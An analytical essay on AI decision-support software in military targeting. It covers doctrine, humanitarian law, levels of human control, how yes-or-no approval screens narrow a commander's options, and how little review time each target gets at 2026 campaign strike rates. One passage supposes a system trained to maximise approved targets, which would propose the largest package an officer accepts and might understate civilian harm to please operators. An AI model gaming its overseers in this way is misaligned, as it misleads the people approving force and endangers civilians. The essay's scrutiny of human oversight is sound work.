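# Human judgement and nominal approval in AI-assisted targeting

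## How targets are chosen, and what part AI and people play

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and how, then checking what the attack achieved. It occupies large staffs of intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders, and for decades the number of people who could read reports and watch drone video limited how many targets an army could handle. Software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) has greatly raised that limit. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps needed 20 people in 2022 for targeting work that had occupied 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. The corps was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting. Ukraine has a system called Delta, and Israel has Gospel and Lavender.

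American officials have responded to worries about this software mainly by saying that a person makes the final decision to attack. The value of that assurance depends on what the person does when making that decision, and on how much people and software have already determined by then.

### What a decision-support system does

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations, but does not itself use force. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe six functions of this software. It takes in data such as drone video, intelligence reports, weather and social media feeds, and links them in one data store. It generates information tailored to each user's role, and it lets users build their own displays. It automates steps that carry out a decision, such as writing and sending orders. It shares its data store with other authorised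 users, and it connects directly to existing military systems, so nobody has to retype coordinates.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the same software by its output. Some systems describe, for instance by marking every vehicle in a satellite image. Some predict, for instance where a convoy will be tomorrow. Others prescribe a course of action, and many systems do more than one of these. They are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, which they think it sometimes weakens.

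An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, whereas a decision-support system produces an output that harms no one until a person acts on it. The difference between them can be small. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how the Maven Smart System automatically passes target data and fire orders to artillery units once a person approves. That approval may be the last human step before the order reaches the battery. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) places military AI on a spectrum of rising autonomy, with analytic tools at the bottom. Policy has mostly treated the two kinds of system as separate. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, blame this omission on the assumption that such systems leave human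 judgement intact.

### One warehouse, from detection to assessment

Suppose an army is fighting near a border, and a warehouse stands on the edge of a town on the enemy's side. This fictional example follows the procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a statement of US targeting doctrine that divides the targeting cycle into six phases. The phases can overlap, and the cycle repeats.

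Targeting starts before anyone has noticed the warehouse. A commander sets an objective, in this case to cut rocket fire on a nearby city, and issues guidance on which kinds of target come first, what counts as adequate identification, and who may approve what. Software has a small part at this stage, as staff can use it to search databases for targets that fit the objective.

Target development comes next, and AI does much of the work. In a hypothetical case, an algorithm that compares satellite images flags lorries at a warehouse that had stood empty. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes a similar start in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, its fictional account of an AI-assisted strike. In it, algorithms flag twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre. Airwars cautions that such detectors may struggle to tell a threat from ordinary change. Lorries at a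 warehouse could easily be ordinary change, so other data have to support treating it as a target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a system that combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and social media posts by nearby civilians. It then presents a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. In the warehouse case, the building ranks fourth of thirty on such a list.

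An analyst now opens a target folder and builds the case for or against an attack, asking how much the enemy's rocket force depends on this store, whether there are others, and how fast the enemy could restock. If the building might also hold food for the town, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means checking that the army has understood what the place is. Vetting is optional, and an unfavourable answer does not bind the commander. Staff must, however, validate the target by confirming that it serves the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law and with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may open fire. They also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. If the warehouse is still a candidate after these steps, someone nominates it, or formally proposes attacking it, and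 it joins a draft list in order of priority.

Software could well improve this phase. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staffs have recently done much of the work in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. An officer with an old copy may not know that a colleague has moved a building from the target list to the no-strike list. A single current record would remove this possible cause of civilian deaths.

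In the third phase, capabilities analysis, planners match a weapon to the target. For a building, the choice depends on whether the commander wants to disable it temporarily, disable it permanently, or destroy its contents and leave it standing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a system that generates strike options by pairing aircraft with munitions to reduce the risk to civilians. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who generally favour decision-support software, doubt that AI tools can do this reliably. They think experienced people still need to do the matching, while the software should gather facts about the available bombs, aircraft and crews. An unreliable option can look the same on a screen as a reliable one. Planners also estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property near the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class all targeting automation as decision support and specify that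 no decision to strike may rest solely on a mechanical or numerical process.

The commander decides in the fourth phase. Staff brief the draft list, and the commander can approve it, reject it or approve it with changes. The commander is therefore approving a list, and in US air planning one cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets. Planners then assign aircraft, crews, refuelling tankers and times. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think algorithms are well suited to that task, which resembles a parcel company's daily routing problem. The standard American timetable allows 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the air missions.

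The facts may change during the fifth phase, execution. If a drone shows men loading the lorries outside the warehouse, officers can switch to a faster sequence that the doctrine calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They detect the target, confirm its identity and position, keep watching it, choose and approve an option, attack, and look at the result. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, an analyst asks the system for new options that use only the forces already on station. The only munition available has a larger blast radius, and the software supplies a new estimate of the harm. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standards of intelligence as in slower planning, but accept that officers may know the target in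 less detail.

Combat assessment follows the strike. Software can compare before-and-after images and sort the pilots' reports. People judge whether the weapon worked, whom it harmed, whether to strike again and, above all, whether rocket fire on the city has fallen. Their answers go into the next round of the cycle.

### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies throughout the targeting process. Its rules on attacks are mainly in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), parallel rules of customary law cover both wars between states and civil wars. Three duties are central to these rules.

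Distinction means that forces may aim an attack only at combatants and other fighters, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. A warehouse is normally a civilian object. It becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if its destruction, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. Because those circumstances can change, an assessment can become outdated. A warehouse full of rockets on Monday may be a civilian object again by Thursday.

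Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for weighing one against the other. A system may estimate that six people live within the blast radius, but somebody has to judge how much military advantage destroying the rockets would bring.

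The third duty is to take precautions in attack. Article 57 of the Protocol, which Queguiner analyses clause by clause, requires constant care to spare civilians and obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target. The ICRC summary adds that they must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian losses, give advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it. Where they have a choice of objectives, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Several of these duties assume that the attacker could use another weapon, choose another target or attack at another time. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether humans must make the judgements involved.

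### Five levels of human control

Since people and software share the work, it helps to have a scale for how they share the decision to attack. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, offers one with five levels, which he adapted from research on how people supervise machines:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets, and a person chooses among them.
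3. Software selects one target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects one target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects the target and attacks with no person involved.

The steps in the middle matter most for decision-support systems. An officer who chooses from a list can compare the warehouse with twenty-nine other candidates and prefer one of them. If the system proposes only the warehouse, the officer can still approve or reject it but has lost the comparison, which was a good part of the choice. In both cases, nothing happens to the warehouse unless the officer acts. Under a time-limited veto, the strike goes ahead unless the officer objects before the deadline, so a distracted or undecided officer in effect approves it.

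Sharkey regards personal deliberation as the ideal and choosing from a list as acceptable if the person really deliberates. He rejects the rest. He objects to approval of a single proposal because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. He argues that a time-limited veto makes this bias worse and undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. To show what a fast veto can lead to, he cites the US Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

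Sharkey's verdict on single approvals seems too sweeping. His scale sorts arrangements by their form, but his conditions for meaningful control mostly concern what the person knows and is able to do. He wants the person to be fully aware of the target area, able to notice changes since the planning, and mentally engaged, with enough time to weigh the target and the likely harm and a quick way to stop the attack. An officer who spends an hour on one proposal, with the original images and a lawyer at hand, may meet those conditions better than one who picks from thirty in two minutes. Sharkey comes close to granting this when he warns that a hurried operator will be tempted to take whatever is at the top of a ranked list. A single operation can also combine levels of the scale. Analysts may pick a warehouse from a machine's list, and a commander may later see it as a lone proposal.

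### In the loop and on the loop

Officials and journalists usually prefer a shorter vocabulary. Warrior Maven uses the lawyer Eric Jensen's definition, in which a person is "in the loop" when the machine cannot make decisions without a human. A person "on the loop" supervises a machine that can act alone, and may step in to stop it. An officer who chooses from a list or approves a single proposal is in the loop, while one who has a limited time to veto is on the loop.

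Both phrases describe a person's position in a sequence, not what that person knows, how long they have or whether they think at all. Nadibaidze and colleagues conclude that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. The Airwars story, which is fiction by a critic of military AI, illustrates how little that person may do. Software gives a man who has entered the community centre a score of seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy's army. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes posts in a dialect the analyst cannot read. The analyst looks at some of it, skips the rest and confirms the score, and the unit's command quickly signs off on the next step. Because a human confirmed every step, everyone stayed in the loop on the usual definition. The story cannot show how often such things happen.

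### The official assurance

Admiral Brad Cooper headed US Central Command, which ran Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In a video released on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the campaign, he said that humans "will always make final decisions" about which targets to fire on, which to spare and when to fire. He added that advanced AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours and sometimes days. US forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). Cooper did not name the AI systems, but press reports identified the Maven Smart System as one of them.

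He has since told a Pentagon briefing that humans are "always in the loop" (New Kerala, 2026). Vice President J.D. Vance has also insisted that military personnel keep the final say, and Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says* shows how easily a final say becomes a yes-or-no role. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, emphasizes the machine's reliability more than the person's decision. He thinks AI could determine which targets to hit, and the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) quotes him as asking that humans be confident it will deliver violence only where people intend.

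Cooper's sentence covers only who makes the final decision. It would be true both of a commander who spent an hour on the warehouse and sent an analyst back for better pictures and of an officer who approved thirty proposals in a row. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, set the more demanding test of whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force". Meeting that test depends partly on how fast the tools work. In June, Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* on software meant to produce new options almost at once. In September, critics at a Washington hearing questioned whether people can check targets as fast as machines propose them, as Oliverio (2026)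 reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. If people cannot keep up, a human could make the final decision and still fail Deptula's test.

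## How a yes-or-no role narrows the options

An officer with plenty of time, good information and sound judgement can still decide very little if the only question is whether to accept one proposal. Deciding to attack means comparing the attack with the alternatives. An article in War on the Rocks about dividing decisions between people and machine-learning software gives the example of a fighter pilot hunting surface-to-air missiles. When she attacks, she is judging that this will do more good on balance than the other things she could do, even if she doesn't think of it that way. Without those alternatives, she would have much less to judge.

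Officials usually say the software plays no part in this comparison. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, quotes the head of the US agency then running Project Maven, who called the Maven Smart System a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". The lawyer Jessica Dorsey thinks such language is misleading. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), she argues that people who see these systems as mere tools have underestimated their effect on decisions, and points to reports that armed forces already use them to select and even nominate targets. Elsewhere she borrows the term "choice architectures" from Taylor Kate Woodcock, another scholar of international law. A choice architecture is the way choices are presented to a person, which influences what that person picks. A targeting screen has a choice architecture, as does a canteen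 that puts fruit in front of the cakes.

### From raw data to one proposal

Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly write that decision-support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". This happens in stages, and each stage can remove an option that the person at the end would have preferred.

The narrowing begins with filtering. No one can watch every camera, so software decides which feeds an analyst sees first. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a training exercise in which Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, played for the enemy side, which had an AI system watching a hotel's surveillance cameras. A member of the other team left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system failed to track this person and ranked the feed below others with more confident matches, though nothing had malfunctioned. Later another sensor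 suggested that someone had left the building, and an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the person by an uneven walk. Talbert offers this single anecdote only as an illustration, but it shows why such an omission is hard to catch. An analyst who checked every match at the top of the queue would have found nothing wrong with any of them.

Somebody also has to define what counts as a candidate. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), discusses software that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave. If its developers had few examples of people with disabilities, it may flag a civilian who walks with an aid. Definitions can also exclude alternatives to attacking. Every entry in a target database is something to attack, so waiting until dark cannot appear on the list unless the designers have made special provision for it.

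Ranking candidate targets requires some measure of what makes one better than another. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that developers may accidentally reward the wrong thing, so that a system learns to rank easily confirmed, low-value targets above high-value ones. A commander would struggle to notice this, because every entry on the list could be a genuine military target.

Finally, the top entry becomes a proposal with a button to approve it. Talbert points out that if it takes one click to approve a target and five to question it, approval becomes the default.

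Talbert calls the whole pattern the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias. An officer with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the officer never sees the others. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 discounted contrary evidence that was in front of them, so Talbert counts their error as a failure to weigh evidence. Training can make an officer more sceptical of a recommended target, but that scepticism does not reveal the targets the software left out.

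### A perfect judge with two buttons

Suppose the warehouse on the edge of town does contain rockets. A few civilians work there during the day, and it is empty at night. Watching the lorries outside for long enough might also reveal the launchers. The table gives each option a value that combines the military gain with the harm to civilians.

| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| Strike now | 4 |
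| Strike at night, when the building is empty | 9 |
| Keep watching | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 |

No real commander could put lives and rockets on a single scale like this. The numbers are there only to make the logic easy to follow.

These four rows are the officer's option set, which is every available course of action, including waiting and not attacking. An officer who can choose among them picks the night strike and gets 9. Suppose instead that the system proposes striking at once, the officer can only approve or reject, and nothing happens after a rejection. Even a perfect judge, with no bias, no fatigue and unlimited time, would approve, because 4 is better than 0. Approving is the correct choice between those two options, but it leaves the army 5 points worse off than the night strike would have.

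This officer has assessed the proposal flawlessly, without rushing or trusting the machine too much. Those are the faults people usually blame for nominal approval, a yes that the rules require but that involves no real assessment. More training or a longer deadline would change nothing, because the officer could still only answer yes or no to the proposal.

The same reasoning works for any set of numbers. An officer in a yes-or-no role ends up with whichever is better, the proposal or the fallback, which is whatever follows a no. So the loss from the role is:

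loss = value of the best option − the larger of (value of the proposal, value of the fallback)

The loss is zero if the best option is either the system's proposal or the fallback. Under a very good system, the loss from a yes-or-no role may therefore be small. The role also gives protection. If a family has moved into the warehouse and striking now is worth −3, the officer refuses, and the result is 0. A competent approver stops every proposal that is worse than the fallback, but does not help find better attacks. Officials presumably have this protection in mind when they offer human approval as a safeguard.

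A good deal depends on the fallback, which discussions of human control seldom mention. If a rejection sends the drone back to watching the warehouse, the fallback is worth 6. The same officer, faced with the same proposal and the same two buttons, now says no and gains 2 points by it. The fallback can also be terrible. If the enemy is about to fire the rockets at the city, doing nothing might be worth −10, and the officer would then approve a strike worth −5, even if a smaller bomb would have made it worth 3. (The law does not bend in this way. An attack that would cause excessive civilian harm stays unlawful however bad the alternative on the screen is.)

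The missing comparison also matters legally. The duty to take precautions involves comparing one way of attacking with another, which a military lawyer cannot do when the screen shows only the proposal to strike by day. The lawyer may still correctly find that strike proportionate.

In this simple example, any experienced officer would probably think of striking at night, but the idea helps only if the officer can order the strike or ask someone to plan it. If a telephone call to the planners is enough, the officer's role is wider than yes or no, whatever the screen looks like. If the officer has to approve or reject the proposal and move on to the next, the idea has no effect. An officer can therefore lose an option either by not knowing about it or by having no power to choose it, and a list of alternatives would solve only the first problem.

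A role can also shrink without anyone redesigning it. Nadibaidze writes that Israel's Gospel and Lavender may have been meant as databases for intelligence analysts, but that in practice the army appears to have used them to validate targets. Talbert calls the reporting on Lavender politically contested, but infers from it that reviewers may never have been given other targets or the option of not striking, or may have had them in name only. An analyst searching a database chooses which question to pursue, but loses that choice when the same software supplies names to confirm.

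### When silence counts as consent

People often use "veto" for any power to say no. In the strict sense, as on Sharkey's scale, a veto differs from approval because the attack goes ahead unless the person objects.

The perfect judge gets the same results under either arrangement, because this officer always answers in time. The strike worth 4 goes ahead and the strike worth −3 does not. The results differ when some proposals get no answer. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals are sound and the other 10 would hit the wrong people. The officer judges correctly but gets through only 80, and the remaining 20 contain the same mixture, 18 sound and 2 bad. Under approval, those 20 lapse, so the army misses 18 sound strikes and carries out no bad ones. Under a veto, all 20 go ahead, including the 2 bad ones.

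The better default depends on which error does more harm. If the 100 proposals are to shoot down incoming missiles, 18 missed interceptions could be catastrophic, and Talbert accepts that machines may have to act faster than people in such cases. He wants deliberate strikes to stay slow, since they leave time to think and the consequences of a mistake are grave. Bombing a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow is a deliberate strike, and letting silence count as consent to it seems hard to justify.

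Some suppliers want to move people further towards an override role. In *From Decision Overload to Decision Superiority*, the defence contractor SAIC argues for more automation. It recommends that people state their intent instead of picking "A, B or C". Software would then act on that intent, and people would keep the ability to interrupt it. The company argues that choosing among many options slows people down, and that they should save their attention for strategic and ethical judgement. It compares the arrangement to software that allocates computing resources. The comparison is weak for targeting, because an engineer can usually reverse a bad allocation a minute later. An officer who no longer looks at the individual options may also have trouble noticing which of them raises an ethical question.

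An arrangement can also require approval on paper but work much like a veto in practice. Suppose an officer has to write an explanation for saying no but not for saying yes. This is still approval in the strict sense, because nothing happens without a yes, but saying yes takes less effort. Talbert blames organisations that reward speed and punish hesitation, and doubts that any change to the interface can make up for that. Bode (2025) argues more broadly, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, that merely putting a human at the end of the process creates only "the nominal appearance of meaningful human control", and that attention to this last step distracts from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

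### The power to make the only proposal

Political economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) asked what happens when one body, the "agenda setter", controls the proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter wants the largest budget that will pass and knows what the voters want.

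Suppose the model has a single voter, whose ideal budget is $10 million, and the fallback is $4 million. The voter likes a budget less the further it is from $10 million in either direction. The fallback is $6 million below the ideal, so the voter will accept anything up to $6 million above the ideal, and the setter can propose $16 million. At $16 million the voter is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. The setter gets $16 million from a voter who wanted $10 million, although the setter deceived no one and the voter made no mistake.

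When the fallback is below the ideal, the most the setter can get is twice the ideal minus the fallback. If the ideal is 10, a fallback of 8 gives a limit of 12, and a fallback of 0 gives a limit of 20. The paper's main result is that the setter can get more when the consequences of a no are worse. Trying to control spending by making a government agency justify its whole budget from zero therefore strengthens the agency's bargaining position if nobody wants to lose the programme. Romer and Rosenthal suggested a test in Oregon, where a school district's fallback depended on a tax base from 1916. They predicted that districts with a low base would, other things being equal, spend more. They were still developing the test when they published, so the paper has no measurements to confirm the prediction.

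The analogy with targeting is fairly close when a proposal comes as a package. Suppose a commander wants to hit ten buildings tonight, the existing plan covers four, and the system offers a package of sixteen with no way to remove any. If the commander dislikes hitting too many buildings as much as hitting too few, sixteen is just acceptable, because it is as far from ten as four is. The result about fallbacks also carries over, so a commander whose city is under rocket fire will accept packages that the same commander would refuse on a quiet day.

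The analogy is weaker for the setter. A school superintendent who asks for 16 wants the money and has worked out how much the voters will accept. Software has an objective, a quantity its developers built it to maximise or estimate, but it has no interests and gains nothing from a larger package. If its objective matches the commander's, it proposes ten buildings and the commander loses nothing. If the objective is slightly off, it might propose seven buildings or thirteen. There is no general reason for the proposal to be at the limit of what the commander will accept.

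Training could give an AI system the same aim as the setter in the model. If developers rewarded the system for the number of targets in its proposals, but only when an officer approved them, training would favour the largest package that the officer would still approve. This design is hypothetical, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of a related fault, in which a system gives operators the answers they want, for instance by understating the expected harm to civilians. That would widen the range of proposals that an officer accepts.

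The interests in a targeting system belong to people. Greipl stresses that every decision-support system reflects its makers' values, priorities and design choices, and she is wary of the commercial motives of the companies involved. A headquarters that measures success by the number of strikes also has an interest, which it can build into the system's objective or its list of what counts as a candidate target. If targeting has an agenda setter, it is probably an organisation of this kind rather than the program.

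The model also differs from targeting in what the decision-maker knows. Romer and Rosenthal's voter knows that a budget of 10 is possible but has no way to get it. The officer with the warehouse may never learn that a night strike was possible, and in this respect is worse off than the voter.

The 1978 model also has only one vote, whereas a commander sees new proposals in every cycle and could refuse until a better one arrives. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who can make one proposal after another to a legislature. Under certain conditions on the legislators' preferences, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the legislators look ahead. This result does not transfer well to a commander acting alone, because a commander whose approval is necessary can refuse every proposal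 and keep the present position, whereas a legislator can be outvoted each time. Holding out works as long as the present position is tolerable and does not get worse while the commander waits.

### Human staffs filter options too

A serious objection to this argument is that commanders have never seen all the options. Staff officers read the reports, drop most of the possibilities and brief a few, and a commander who had to consider everything would never decide anything. If filtering by staff is compatible with command, it is not obvious why filtering by software should threaten it.

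Recent experiments strengthen the objection. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of exercises called DASH, in which AI tools and human planners drew up plans for the same problems. In the second exercise, they had to work out how to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* adds that two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions to some 20 problems within an hour. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third exercise people took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their options were viable, while the AI tools took less than a minute and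 the best of them reached 97%. On these figures, human staff narrow the options more than the software does, so anyone who worries about lost options should welcome the software.

The figures need some care. After the second exercise, Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the machine's plans would have worked, and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. The Air Force's own account nevertheless rates the software as being as accurate as people. The simulation in the third exercise did not fully include weather, which people had to add by hand, so the 97% is weak evidence about that kind of error. The comparison also sets the best tool's score against a figure for human performance as a whole. Still, it would be odd to dismiss a gap as large as the one between 97% and 48%.

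The second exercise doesn't address the most important choice in the warehouse example, which is whether to strike or keep watching. The organisers had already picked the targets, so ten ways to strike the warehouse would all fall in the top half of the table. The number of solutions is also a problem. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem, and no commander reads 300 plans. Somebody, or more likely some program, has to cut them down, and the commander again sees a short list without knowing how it was chosen.

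A better reply to the objection is that a commander can examine and change how a staff filters the options. A commander who hears a staff briefing can ask why nobody has proposed a night strike, and may learn that there was a good reason or that nobody had thought of it. The commander can also send the plan back with instructions, and can see disagreement. If the intelligence officer thinks the warehouse holds food and the planner thinks it holds rockets, they may well argue in the room. If a system combines both sources into a confidence level of 70%, the commander can't tell from that number that they conflict.

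Woodcock acknowledges in the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026) that targeting staffs already make errors, but she finds that AI reproduces errors systematically and in a way that is hard to contest. If one headquarters overlooks the option of a night strike, another may still consider it, but if both use the same software and its developers left that option out, neither will see it.

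This reply is only partly right, because people do not always provide these advantages and software sometimes does. A staff that knows what its general likes can present one serious plan and two weak ones, and junior officers may keep their doubts to themselves. With software, the analyst in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example could send the proposal back, and got new options when the target was about to move. A system built on a language model can also answer questions about its proposals, although a fluent answer does not prove that the ranking was produced in the way it describes. Dissent is probably the hardest of the three advantages to reproduce. A lawyer who objects may know something that the planner does not and has to answer for the advice, while counter-arguments from the software that made the proposal draw on much the same data.

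The objection defeats the version of the argument in which only machines narrow a commander's options. Talbert concedes this when he writes that AI accelerates an old failure. But the objection does not justify the yes-or-no role. A general who sees one slide from a human staff, and can only approve or reject it, loses the option of the night strike just as the officer at the screen does.

It also matters who has the power to question a proposal and send it back. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the analyst uses this power. The commander shares it if they can ask the analyst for something different, but not if the proposal arrives from another headquarters and they can only approve or reject it, even though someone earlier in the process had a real choice.

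## How much time each decision gets

A person with the power to send a proposal back still needs time to find out whether to use it. How much time there is on average comes from a simple division:

time per target = available reviewing time ÷ number of nominations

Suppose one commander must approve every target personally, never sleeps and does nothing else. With 1,000 nominations in 24 hours, the commander has 86 seconds for each, and with 2,000 over 96 hours, 173 seconds. In that time the commander has to open the file, learn what the building is, consider who might be near it and decide.

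Software makes this problem worse when it increases the number of nominations and nobody adds reviewing hours. If reviewing one target properly takes ten minutes, a commander can review 144 in 24 hours. If 1,000 arrive in that time, the other 856 get no proper review, however skilled or conscientious the commander is. The commander can let them lapse, pass them to somebody else or approve them on trust. If the headquarters treats a lapsed target as a failure and nobody else is available to review them, the commander will probably approve them on trust, and approval becomes a formality.

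### Several reviewers and old target files

The 86-second figure is an illustration, not a measurement from a real campaign. In practice, commanders delegate. If ten officers share the 1,000 nominations, each officer gets 100 a day and has about 14 minutes per nomination. Giving every target half an hour would take 500 hours of work a day, which 63 people could do in eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could presumably find 63 people, so a shortage of reviewing time is partly the result of staffing decisions.

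How the reviewers divide the work also matters. Five officers who each take a fifth of the list have about seven minutes per target. If all five review every target in turn, each has only 86 seconds per target, although the total time spent on each target is the same. The second arrangement gives five chances to catch a mistake, but only if each officer examines the file instead of signing it on the assumption that the other four have checked it.

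The average also hides differences between targets. A reviewer can reasonably spend ten seconds on a missile launcher in open desert and an hour on a warehouse at the edge of a town, provided someone has already established which kind of target each one is.

Much of the work on a target can happen long before the strike. *The Ultimate Lawyer Is the Commander*, the Ukrainian site Hvylya's retelling of a report in The Economist, says that US Central Command draws on a database of thousands of possible targets and prepares air orders two days ahead. A target hit on Monday may have had its main review on Saturday, or a year earlier.

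*The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary by Burak Oktenli for the British defence institute RUSI, treats the time each decision gets as the central question of command. Oktenli compares two American operations against Iran. In Midnight Hammer, in June 2025, seven bombers attacked nuclear sites according to a script. Planners had matched weapons to targets well in advance, so the crews had few large choices left. In Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026, Oktenli thinks the speed of the process left no time for a necessary check on whether the data were still true. His example is the strike on a school in Minab on the first day.

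Oktenli concedes that a few nuclear sites, watched for years, are easier to strike accurately than a long and varied list, and that no army can script every operation. His contrast is still too sharp, because the first day of Epic Fury also relied heavily on preparation. In the Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says planning against this set of targets took months and in some cases years. This preparation gives reviewers more time than the arithmetic suggests, but files can go out of date in the meantime, and somebody must then have enough time on the day to notice.

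### The pace of the campaign against Iran

Caine said that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The figure for the first four days comes from a court filing. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, had sued Elon Musk's company xAI over air pollution from gas turbines that power its data centres. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and filed a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. According to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Stanley credited xAI's chatbot Grok with helping US forces to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets". Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the declaration as sworn and quotes its timeframe, "within 96 hours". Grok runs inside the Maven Smart System.

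Stanley was arguing that harm to xAI would harm national security, which gave him a reason to give Grok generous credit. C4ISRNET notes that he did not explain how operators used Grok. The number of targets is better supported, since the US military had already announced more than 2,000 in four days during the campaign.

The pace then slowed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The table shows how much time each of these rates would leave per target if a single commander worked without sleep.

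| Period | Targets struck | Time per target for one person |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 | 173 seconds |
| After day 10, each day | 300 to 500 | 173 to 288 seconds |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 253 seconds |

These are counts of targets struck. Reviewers presumably also looked at targets they rejected, which would leave less time for each. Extra reviewers and work done before the war would leave more. The Pentagon has published the number of targets but apparently nothing on how long reviews took, so outsiders can't tell whether each one took two minutes or two days. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target, and quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who worries that approval could become a formality. Her worry is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that approval did become one.

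The bombing campaign in Iran was fast by historical standards. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) estimates that US and Israeli forces hit about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours. The coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit just over 3,000. Israel averaged about 478 a day in the first weeks of its 2023 campaign in Gaza, and the American campaign in Yemen in 2025 averaged fewer than 20. Only Israel's opening attack on Hezbollah in Lebanon in September 2024 was comparable. It hit 1,600 targets in a day, but the rate fell to 280 a day later that week. Airwars warns that armies count targets differently, so small differences between these figures mean little.

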